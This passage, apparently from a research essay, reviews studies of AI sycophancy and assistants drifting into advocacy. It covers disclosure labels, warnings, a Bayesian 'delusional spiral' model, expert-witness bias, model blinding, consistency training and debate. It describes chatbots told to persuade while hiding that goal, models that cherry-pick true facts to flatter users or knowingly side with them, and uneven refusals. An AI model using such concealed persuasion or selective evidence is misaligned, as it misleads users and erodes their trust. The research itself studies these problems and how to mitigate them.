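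| Disclosure of side and instructions | "This assistant has instructions to argue for a four-day week" | Its direction and its source |
| Notice of a change of role | "From here on, I am giving only the case for a four-day week" | Its direction and when it began |

### AI labels

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment with 1,500 UK adults. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot was instructed to win support for an assigned policy with facts and evidence, and to conceal that goal. One group saw no notice, another saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's side and instructions. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

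| Notice | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, side and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made almost no difference. After adjusting for participants' starting views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect of more than about two points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. In the group with no label, 98% also knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

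Labels also seem to do little to reduce the persuasiveness of written arguments, where the source is less obvious. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were given no author. The messages raised support by almost 10 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. The researchers had chosen little-discussed policies on which people were easy to persuade, so the messages had plenty of influence for a label to reduce.

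### Disclosing the side and the instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller notice halved the chatbot's influence. Before the chat, participants read a card stating that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and would not admit to persuading them. The card also named the policy it would argue for and quoted the instructions. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner reminded them of the chatbot's purpose throughout the conversation.

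The notice worked by making people argue with the chatbot. Participants who saw it were more likely to look for flaws in the chatbot's points, and about 16% openly disagreed at least once, compared with 7% of those who saw no notice. They also stayed engaged, writing slightly more messages. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative but were hardly any angrier. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues.

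The notice probably had a larger effect on people who took it in. Only 79% of those shown the notice could recall it afterwards, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who took it in, compared with 6.7 points among everyone who was shown it.

The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered. Participants learned all at once which side the chatbot was on, what method it used and that it had been told to conceal its purpose, and the last of these might make anyone suspicious. People may also stop paying attention to such notices after seeing a few dozen.

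Companies and campaigns have a reason not to volunteer this information. Participants who saw the full notice considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organizations that used them. The AI label had neither effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

### Warning users about sycophancy

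The chatbot in that experiment argued for the same policy whatever the participant thought, but Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied one that took the user's side. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, they had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw a blank banner above the chat. The others saw an AI label, a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

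The table gives each banner's effect in standard deviations, compared with no banner. A useful warning would make people feel less in the right and more willing to repair the relationship.

| Banner | Perceived objectivity of the AI | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
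| Warning with harms | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Both warnings significantly reduced how objective people thought the chatbot was, how much they trusted it and how interested they were in using it again. Neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what users think of the AI without changing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

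The explicit warnings may have had a small benefit. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. By that standard, they could rule out a useful effect of the longer warning on willingness to repair. The other three results for the explicit warnings were inconclusive because the confidence intervals included both no effect and an effect slightly above 0.15.

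Even the largest reduction within the interval for the longer warning would be modest, at 0.20 standard deviations in how right people felt. If these ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, that would be 0.3 points. Cheng and colleagues found a gap of about one point when they compared endorsing and disapproving chatbots in a similar live chat.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons a warning might fail. Sycophancy may work partly by making people feel understood and cared for, and neither warning reduced that feeling. Users may also accept that AI flatters other people but doubt that it is flattering them. Or they may believe they understand the system well enough to rely on it after reading the warning.

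Warnings have had similarly limited effects in other settings. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a paper by Marvel and Ju (2026), *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, which found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a warning about AI-generated text lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of a particular misleading article on their reasoning.

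### Why the results seem to conflict

Disclosure halved the influence of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, while Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings had no clear effect on behaviour. One possible reason is that the warnings were weaker. A single line saying that a chatbot "may" agree with someone is easier to ignore than a full page of instructions to change that person's mind.

The effect sizes support the explanation that warnings may weakly affect both perception and influence, rather than perception alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure raised awareness of being persuaded by about 0.5 standard deviations and perceived manipulation by 0.36, and it cut persuasion by 0.25. The sycophancy warnings changed perceptions by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. A proportionate effect on how right people felt would be about 0.1, which is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues measured, but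 their sample was too small to distinguish that from zero. The results for willingness to repair fit this explanation less well, especially the −0.01 for the longer warning.

Another possible reason is that people respond differently when an assistant is on their side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) provide some evidence in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They asked 2,144 Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then spent three rounds trying to correct a claim each participant believed. Before this exchange, some participants read a general notice about bias in AI, and others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed.

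With no notice, belief in the claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who read a strong message about opposing bias, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other party, it fell by only 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion. Both this message and a milder version reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice did. The strong message also made people write and argue more, much as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure did.

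People told that a source favours their opponents have a motive to look for flaws in its arguments, but a user told that an assistant favours their own side would have to look for flaws in arguments they already accept. The manager might even feel reassured if an otherwise sceptical assistant seemed to agree with him.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr have some evidence against this explanation. Some of their participants already supported the policy that the chatbot was promoting. These supporters argued with the chatbot less overall than opponents did, but the disclosure increased counterarguing about as much in both groups. However, the researchers compared the disclosure's effects on the two groups only for anger and counterarguing, and did not report whether it reduced persuasion equally in both. Their data are public, so others could check.

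The studies also measured different things. People may find it easier to revise an opinion about a policy than to decide that they treated a friend badly. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Marvel and Ju found that warnings failed in political discussions too.

Warnings also had a drawback in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study. ChatGPT was arguing for the mainstream view among economists, so the warnings made people less likely to accept a correction. The researchers told Democrats and Republicans opposite things about the direction of ChatGPT's bias, and the warnings reduced its influence on both groups. Readers evidently discount an argument because of what they hear about its source, whether or not the argument is sound or the claim about the source is true.

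### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out which difference matters, researchers would need to vary the message and the assistant's side in the same experiment. They could recruit managers who have a view on the four-day week and use the ten findings from earlier sections. Each conversation would start with one finding for the change and one against. The assistant would then report four more findings, all supporting either the manager's side or the opposite side, chosen at random.

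Managers on each side would receive either no message or one of the four in the table. The general warning would have to be that the assistant "may favour one side", since a warning about agreement would be false for half the participants. The notice that the assistant's role has changed would appear after the first two findings. Another group would hear all ten findings, which would show how confident people should be after a fair answer.

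Suppose that disclosing the assistant's side cuts persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations when the assistant opposes the user and has no effect when it agrees. With about 500 people in each of this design's eleven groups, or 5,500 in total, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Repeating the experiment with personal conflicts would show whether the topic also matters.

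### What an ideal reasoner gains from a warning

People may fail to use a warning because they are careless or because they enjoy agreement. To test whether a user with neither weakness would be safe, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated one who updates beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. An earlier model by Batista and Griffiths covered only a user who assumes the assistant's examples are a fair sample. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the assistant may be selecting its examples.

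The user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. In the simulation it is true, but the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to the user's current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
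3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it acts as a sycophant and gives whatever reply most increases the user's confidence in the stated opinion. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates and starts the next round.

Chandra and colleagues compared two kinds of sycophant. One can invent a fact if neither of the two real facts suits the user. The other, a factual sycophant, must choose between the real ones. The table shows how often each replies in support of the falsehood if it behaves as a sycophant every time.

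| Chatbot | User has just stated the falsehood | User has just stated the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Factual sycophant | 64% | 16% |
| Sycophant that can invent facts | 100% | 0% |

When the user is wrong, the factual sycophant can present a true but misleading fact unless both of its facts support the truth. The chance that both do is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the user gets misleading evidence 64% of the time.

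A naive user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each fact multiplies or divides the user's odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. This user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood after seeing twelve more facts for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π from 0 to 1.

With a chatbot that always invented whatever suited the user, half of the naive users ended up in such a spiral. Restricting the chatbot to real facts helped, but even a factual sycophant that slanted one reply in ten caused significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot. If the model runs with no limit on the number of rounds, about 15% of naive users who talk to a factual sycophant that slants every reply eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with under 1% of those who talk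 to an impartial chatbot.

An informed user knows exactly how the sycophant chooses its replies, but not how often it does so. The user starts by considering every rate π from 0 to 1 equally likely, and updates that belief along with the belief about vaccines.

Users who know about the chatbot's role can give each reply the right weight. Suppose a user knows the chatbot is a constant factual sycophant and has just told it that vaccines are dangerous. If vaccines were dangerous, the chatbot would find a supporting fact 84% of the time. If they were safe, it would still find one 64% of the time. A supporting fact therefore multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.3, instead of the 1.5 for an impartial chatbot. A fact that contradicts the user should count for more than usual, multiplying the odds of safety by 0.36 / 0.16 = 2.25, because the chatbot reports one only when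 it finds no supporting fact.

Informed users had far fewer spirals than naive ones, but sycophancy still raised their rate above that of users with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot could invent facts, the increase was significant for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate declined at higher values because a chatbot that nearly always agrees is easy to recognize. When the chatbot could only select among real facts, the rate kept rising with π and was significantly higher from 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing them. A chatbot that always selects facts to please the user still contradicts a mistaken user 36% of the time, so it can easily pass for one that is mostly honest.

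If users underestimate how often the chatbot slants its replies, they give supportive facts too much weight. Even someone who knows the strategy perfectly can be influenced, because selected facts still contain some information. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, which is 60% of defendants. The judge knows how the investigation works and reasons correctly, but still convicts everyone it incriminates, because half of them are guilty.

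The remaining risk in the model is small, however. If vaccines are safe, an informed user's odds on the falsehood, averaged over all possible conversations, stay at 1 to 1 throughout. They can therefore reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π that the user considered possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. But real users are probably much less safe than the model's informed user, since they don't know the chatbot's exact strategy and may not want to discount its support.

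### A notice when the role changes

Each warning described so far appeared before the conversation or stayed on the screen throughout it. None told users which replies were slanted, which the informed user in the model doesn't know either. If the chatbot marked every reply it had chosen to please the user, the user would no longer have to guess how often it did so, and could multiply the odds by 1.3 after a marked supportive fact and by 1.5 after an unmarked one. The limit of one conversation in 99 would then apply to every chatbot, instead of only to the average.

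A notice like this would also be more specific than a general warning and would arrive when the user needs it. None of the experiments described here tested one, so its effect on real people is uncertain. For example, the manager might have made up his mind before the notice appeared. He might also take the absence of a notice as a guarantee that a reply is neutral. If the assistant marked only half of its slanted replies, he could trust the unmarked half more than he would have with no notices at all.

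The hardest part of telling users about the role is producing the notice. An assistant may not know that its role has changed, so a company would need a separate system to detect the change. Requiring users to ask explicitly for advocacy would be cheaper, but it wouldn't help when an assistant drifts without being asked.

### How disclosure can change the adviser

Telling people about an adviser's bias can also affect the adviser, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Estimators judged the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance and a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimate was accurate and others more when it was high, and told some of the estimators about the payment for high estimates.

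Advisers who earned more from accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more from high estimates suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about the payment, and about $24 if they did. The estimators discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates became less accurate. The researchers suggested that the advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had fair warning, and that they may also have expected the estimators to discount the advice and exaggerated more because of it.

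Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found similar effects in further experiments in 2011. But later work showed that disclosure can improve advice. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to refuse it if they would otherwise have to disclose it. In 2019, Sah found that disclosure reduced bias where professional norms clearly put the client first. Disclosure therefore seems to do most harm when advisers can't avoid the conflict and have no strong norm against exploiting it.

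Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment couldn't detect whether a notice changes a chatbot's arguments, because their chatbot had no information about which notice the participant had seen. In a commercial product, the notice might be included in the model's prompt. The model might then become more careful, or it might argue one side because the user has been warned. Companies can check by running a stance-swap test with and without the notice in the prompt.

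Training could also produce something like the advisers' strategic exaggeration. If a campaign trained a chatbot to change the minds of people who had read a disclosure, the training would reward whatever overcame their scepticism. An assistant trained on user satisfaction might exaggerate more or less, since warned users may rate flattery lower. Developers may also feel less pressure to fix a slanted assistant once they have put a warning above it.

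### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, two days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting data. Its first paragraph requires providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is an AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless this is already obvious. Other parts of the article cover matters such as deepfakes and the marking of AI-generated content, but the article does not require providers to disclose which side a chatbot is arguing for or when that changes.

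Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that a notice of this kind will do almost nothing to reduce a chatbot's influence. It still serves people's interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human, and a label may matter more in a social media feed, where the source is less obvious. But a provider could fully comply by putting a line at the top of the chat, even if the assistant then gave the manager five benefits and one drawback.

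Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising. Those rules require political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to target a person, the advertisement must also explain the main reasons for the targeting. The rules don't govern chatbots, but a similar duty could require a campaign to disclose its chatbot's purpose and instructions, as in the experiment.

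Publishing the assistant's instructions would work less well for role slippage, because nobody has told the assistant to take the manager's side. The instructions may even ask for balance, in which case publishing them would reassure the manager about a slanted answer. A more useful disclosure would describe how the assistant behaves in a stance-swap test. For example, a company might tell users that, in tests on the four-day week, its assistant gave supporters all five benefits and one of the five costs, and gave opponents two benefits and four costs.

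## Remedies used for human experts and their AI versions

Courts have long faced expert witnesses who slant their opinions towards the party that hired them. Lawyers and researchers have tried hiding the client's identity from the expert, requiring the expert to report evidence against the client, and having an open advocate for each side argue before a judge. All three remedies now have AI versions, which, unlike disclosure, change what the user reads.

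### Experts who scored the same files differently

Opposing experts often disagree, but that may only be because lawyers hire people who already lean their way. Neal's *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (2016) reports a survey of 206 American forensic psychologists, in which those with less support for the death penalty were more likely to accept capital cases only from the defence or the court. Such a lean is fixed, whereas an expert showing the human equivalent of role slippage changes their opinion with the client. To detect that change, researchers have to assign experts to clients at random.

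In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues had about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists score real case files of sexual offenders for what the experts thought was a state agency. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert first spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. The experts then scored the same files with two common risk-assessment instruments.

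On the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher than the defence's on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist scored from 0 to 40. Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, puts the significant differences at 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a prosecution expert picked at random would give a higher score than a defence expert 65 to 73% of the time. On the Static-99R, a more standardized instrument, the differences were 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

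The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) adds that the experts knew about the problem in general but often had a "blind spot" about their own vulnerability.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes two research teams that used the same letters from opposing lawyers. Only one team found the bias. In the paper's own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students read an ambiguous file about suspected child abuse after receiving a letter and a phone summary from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The client made no significant difference to how credible they found the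 allegation, but it affected which evidence they called most important.

Otzipka and Volbert scored each person's chosen evidence from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the alleged victim). People working for the defence scored 0.19 lower on average than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Half of that gap, about 0.1, is roughly comparable to the slippage that a stance-swap test measures. The study is still the closest human parallel to an assistant that slants its evidence, because the participants selected different facts without openly reaching different verdicts.

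### How taking a side changes beliefs

An advocate might slant a report while privately keeping a fair view of the case, as lawyers learn to do. In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) report ten experiments with 3,104 Americans that tested whether people can do this.

In the first experiment, participants learned as fact that an executive called Harrison either had or had not embezzled $1.5 million. The researchers then randomly assigned them to defend or prosecute him in a game, with $10 bonuses for the best players. Participants only had to press the space bar to remove the word "guilty" or "innocent" from the screen, so nobody had to compose an argument. Even so, defenders attributed 77% of Harrison's good deeds, such as carrying an old woman's groceries, to his true self, compared with 48% for prosecutors. Defenders attributed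 33% of his bad deeds to his true self, compared with 69% for prosecutors.

Professional lawyers did much the same in two experiments with 200 lawyers each. Each lawyer imagined working either for a man accused of stealing trade secrets or for the company suing him. In the first experiment, the man's lawyers attributed 69% of his good deeds to his true self, and the company's lawyers attributed 49%. In the second, lawyers who correctly judged whether he had stolen the secrets had a chance to win $200, but the figures were still 65% and 45%.

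The bias also appears quickly. *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found it in law students within 40 minutes of giving them a side, and reminding them to be neutral did not help.

These findings are about human belief, and a language model may not work the same way. Researchers could run a simple test by asking an assistant for a persuasive speech in favour of banning phones in schools, then for a neutral assessment in the same conversation, and comparing that assessment with one from a new conversation. Until someone has done so, a school governor who wants both a speech and an assessment would be wise to ask for them in separate conversations.

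### Blinding human experts

If knowing who the client is biases experts, the obvious remedy is not to tell them. In 2010 the legal scholar Christopher Robertson proposed having an intermediary choose the expert and pass on the case file without revealing which side had asked for an opinion.

In 2012, Robertson and David Yokum tested how jurors would react to blinded experts by showing a staged malpractice trial to 275 mock jurors. The jurors found a blinded expert more credible, and having one roughly doubled a side's odds of winning. That gives lawyers a reason to use blinded experts, but it doesn't show that the experts' opinions were better.

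Asbestos lawsuits offer some evidence of how experts' opinions differ when they work for one side. In a 2004 study, Joseph Gitlin and colleagues had independent specialists reread 492 chest X-rays. The plaintiffs' readers had reported possible asbestos damage in 96% of them, and the independent readers in less than 5%. Lawyers had chosen the original readers, so the gap reflects both how they were selected and the effect of working for a client.

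Blinding also leaves the client free to drop an unwelcome opinion, so a court may still see a one-sided sample of opinions.

### Blinding a language model

A human expert can't forget having met a client, but a developer can start a fresh copy of a model that has never seen the user's opinion. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on 60 disputes between two people, over matters such as an overhanging tree or a roommate's dirty dishes. Every prompt contained both people's accounts in full, one labelled as the user's side and the other as "their side", so swapping the labels changed which person was the user without changing the facts.

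Christian and Mazor had two models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, answer "You" or "Them" and measured how far the labels shifted the log-odds of siding with the same person. The average shift towards the user was 9.3 in GPT-4.1 and 16.1 in Qwen. In a dispute the model would otherwise consider even, a shift of 9.3 raises the probability that it sides with a given person from about 1% to 99%.

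Instructions did not solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to ignore which person was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, a shift of 2.5 to 6.6 remained. When they told it not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and moved 5.9 against the user. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 with every instruction they tried.

The blinded version worked in three steps:

1. The researchers replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side".
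2. A fresh copy of the model read this version and chose a side.
3. The original model, which knew who the user was, read the copy's verdict and gave the final answer.

GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. Sycophancy was much lower than with instructions alone but still statistically significant, because the models were more likely to follow verdicts that favoured the user. GPT-4.1 followed 83% of these and 76% of those that went against the user.

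Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic. Another possible explanation is that a model that had seen the labels rated the user's case as stronger and overruled its blinded copy for that reason. Either way, a developer could avoid the problem by giving the user the blinded copy's answer directly.

The blinded copy has to be separate. In a related test of race and gender bias in yes-or-no decisions, Christian and Mazor put a redacted version of the case into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that. This removed any significant bias for or against particular groups. But GPT-4.1's answers were further from a truly blinded copy's, by 7.3 log-odds on average, compared with 3.9 with no special instruction.

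The models also could not redact reliably. When they had a tool for consulting a fresh copy of themselves, they rarely used it for the disputes, and they often left out information the copy needed.

### What an adviser loses by not knowing the user

Removing the labels in these disputes lost no relevant information, because the prompt already included both sides and the only question was who was right. But someone who asks for advice usually gives only one account, and some of the details that reveal their opinion are also relevant to the answer.

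If a manager is considering a four-day week, software could safely delete "I'm keen on this idea", but not his report that his staff loved a trial in March, because that is also evidence. It also couldn't safely delete his statement that he would pay more overtime to keep his staff, because an adviser who didn't know this would have to give the same recommendation to a manager with the opposite priorities.

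One compromise is to blind the assistant only for the part of the work that shouldn't depend on the manager. A fresh copy would receive the facts about the company, including the trial, and list the findings on each side with their strength. The assistant that knows the manager's priorities would then explain what the findings mean for him, with the original list attached. It could still slant the explanation, but if it left out four of the five drawbacks, the manager could find them in the list. Christian and Mazor did not test an arrangement like this.

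The manager's tone and choice of facts can still reveal his opinion after the software has removed every explicit statement of it. He will also reveal it again each time he objects, so a blinded copy would have to reassess the question after every message, using only the new evidence in that message.

### The court expert's duty

English civil courts allow experts to know who hired them but require them to put the court first. Under Rule 35.3, quoted in ACCA's *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Part 35* (2023), an expert's duty to help the court "overrides any obligation" to whoever instructs or pays them. Under the practice direction, reproduced in ACCA's *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Practice Direction 35* (2023), experts should not act as advocates and should consider all material facts, including those that might detract from their opinion. Where opinion on a question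 varies, the report must summarize the range. It must end with a statement that the expert understands their duty to the court and has complied with it.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) does not apply to an expert who only advises one party in private, but it begins to apply if that expert later gives evidence. An AI assistant's role can change in the opposite direction, from neutral adviser to user's advocate, without anything to mark it.

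There is little evidence that stating the duty changes what experts do. Short had 38 students read an interrogation transcript, a defence lawyer's emails and an expert's report for the defence. About half of them also read a summary of the equivalent duty in Ontario, which did not make them less inclined to side with the defence. But the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations, and the students were not experts writing their own reports.

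Requiring people to consider the other side has not worked well either. One of the two teams that Otzipka and Volbert describe told participants to look for evidence on both sides, but the bias persisted. In their own study, Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants record in a table whether each piece of evidence fitted each of three explanations. The gap between the two sides' choice of evidence was 0.23 with the table and 0.14 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

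The law firm Fenwick Elliott reports that Mr Justice Fraser warned of a "worrying trend" of experts failing to comply with their duties. His remark doesn't show how experts would behave without those duties.

The expert's duty may work mainly by giving other people grounds to object. The opposing party can send written questions about the report and cross-examine the expert, and a judge can criticize the expert in a published decision. An assistant's user has no opposing party. Telling a model in its system prompt to report adverse evidence therefore copies the expert's statement without the people who enforce it.

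### Training a model to treat both sides alike

A developer can supply some of the missing enforcement during training. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about topics from opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and gun rights. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long, sweeping critique of Christianity on request, but refused to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered something narrower. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, so a reader has to compare them to notice the difference.

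Phan and colleagues measured sentiment consistency and helpfulness consistency. Sentiment consistency is high when the model frames the two topics being compared in similar ways, as judged against a list of 38 techniques that includes cherry-picking and selective caveats. Helpfulness consistency is high when the model gives substantial answers instead of hedging or refusing. They trained for both because a model could achieve the first by being equally evasive about everything, or the second by arguing uncritically for whatever the user requested.

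For each topic in the framing part of the training, a model first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. An AI judge then placed each new answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between these two anchors, and the reward was:

reward = balance × helpfulness

Balance is highest at 3, the midpoint. Because the two scores are multiplied, an evenly worded but useless answer receives no reward. Answers to a separate set of prompts were rewarded only for helpfulness.

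The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts in total. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge during training and GPT-5.5 to measure the results.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

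The small trained model scored better than every larger model in the study on both measures. Its score on Anthropic's even-handedness prompts, which were not used in training, also rose from 82% to 98%. By comparison, adding Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions to Claude's prompt made its framing more consistent but its answers less helpful by about the same amount.

These results concern a fixed lean. The requests varied the topic but not the user's opinion, and each conversation had one turn. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a model that picks up a user's politics over a long conversation and adjusts to them.

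They suggest extending the method to sycophancy, with a flattering answer and a contrarian one as the anchors. This would need care, because the midpoint between flattery and contradiction is the right answer only when the evidence is evenly split. A reward that compared the answers given to a supporter and an opponent would avoid that problem.

Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They trained models to answer a question containing an irrelevant cue, such as the user's suggested answer, as they would without it. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic. In effect, the model learns to behave like a blinded copy of itself, so there is no need to run a second copy for each answer. But because the training target is the model's own answer without the cue, the method doesn't correct any fixed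 lean or omission in that answer.

### Two open advocates

Courts also hear a declared advocate for each side, so neither has to be neutral. AI researchers call this arrangement debate and usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues to a judge for an answer that is wrong half the time.

Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate and consultancy with human advocates in 2023. The advocates could read a long story, while the judges had to answer questions about it without seeing the text. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The debates were also about a third shorter.

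Two studies from 2024 replaced the human advocates with models. Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same kind of reading task and found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Debate also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed without such a text.

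Those judges had no stake in the answers, whereas a user often has a firm opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about Covid-19 and climate change. Debate made their judgements 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy did. On Covid-19, the gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and about 5 for sceptics. So debate can help people whose starting view is wrong, though it seems to help them less than it helps others.

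These experiments used questions with known answers. On a question such as the four-day week, two skilled advocates could make uneven evidence look evenly divided, as a two-column layout can. Both could also leave out a finding that suits neither. A debater may also win by making an argument too complicated to check. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras tried to solve this problem in 2025 with a modified form of debate.

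### When a single advocate chooses its side

Randomly assigning the consultant a side is a harsh test, since few assistants argue for wrong answers half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. When it chose a wrong answer, judges believed it more often than they believed a debater who also chose a wrong answer but had an opponent.

A little arithmetic shows why the method of choosing matters. Let a be how often the advocate argues for the correct answer, c how often the user accepts a correct case, and w how often the user accepts a wrong one. The user ends up with the right answer at this rate:

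accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

The numbers in this table are invented. The last row assumes that users are initially right 60% of the time and readily accept arguments for what they already believe.

| How the advocate gets its side | a | c | w | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| By its own assessment of the evidence | 90% | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| By copying the user's opinion | 60% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

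An advocate that follows its own assessment can be very useful, although the user will still accept most of its mistakes. The last row shows an assistant in role slippage. Its choice of side adds no information to the user's own opinion, so a user who began at 60% finishes at 61%, probably with more confidence. Making the assistant more knowledgeable wouldn't help unless the knowledge affected which side it took, and making it more persuasive could raise w further.

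### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the user has to do | Main cost | Slippage that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Separate facts from opinions, or let software do it | Redaction and an extra model run for each reply | The facts or tone reveal the user's opinion, or the assistant slants the findings when applying them |
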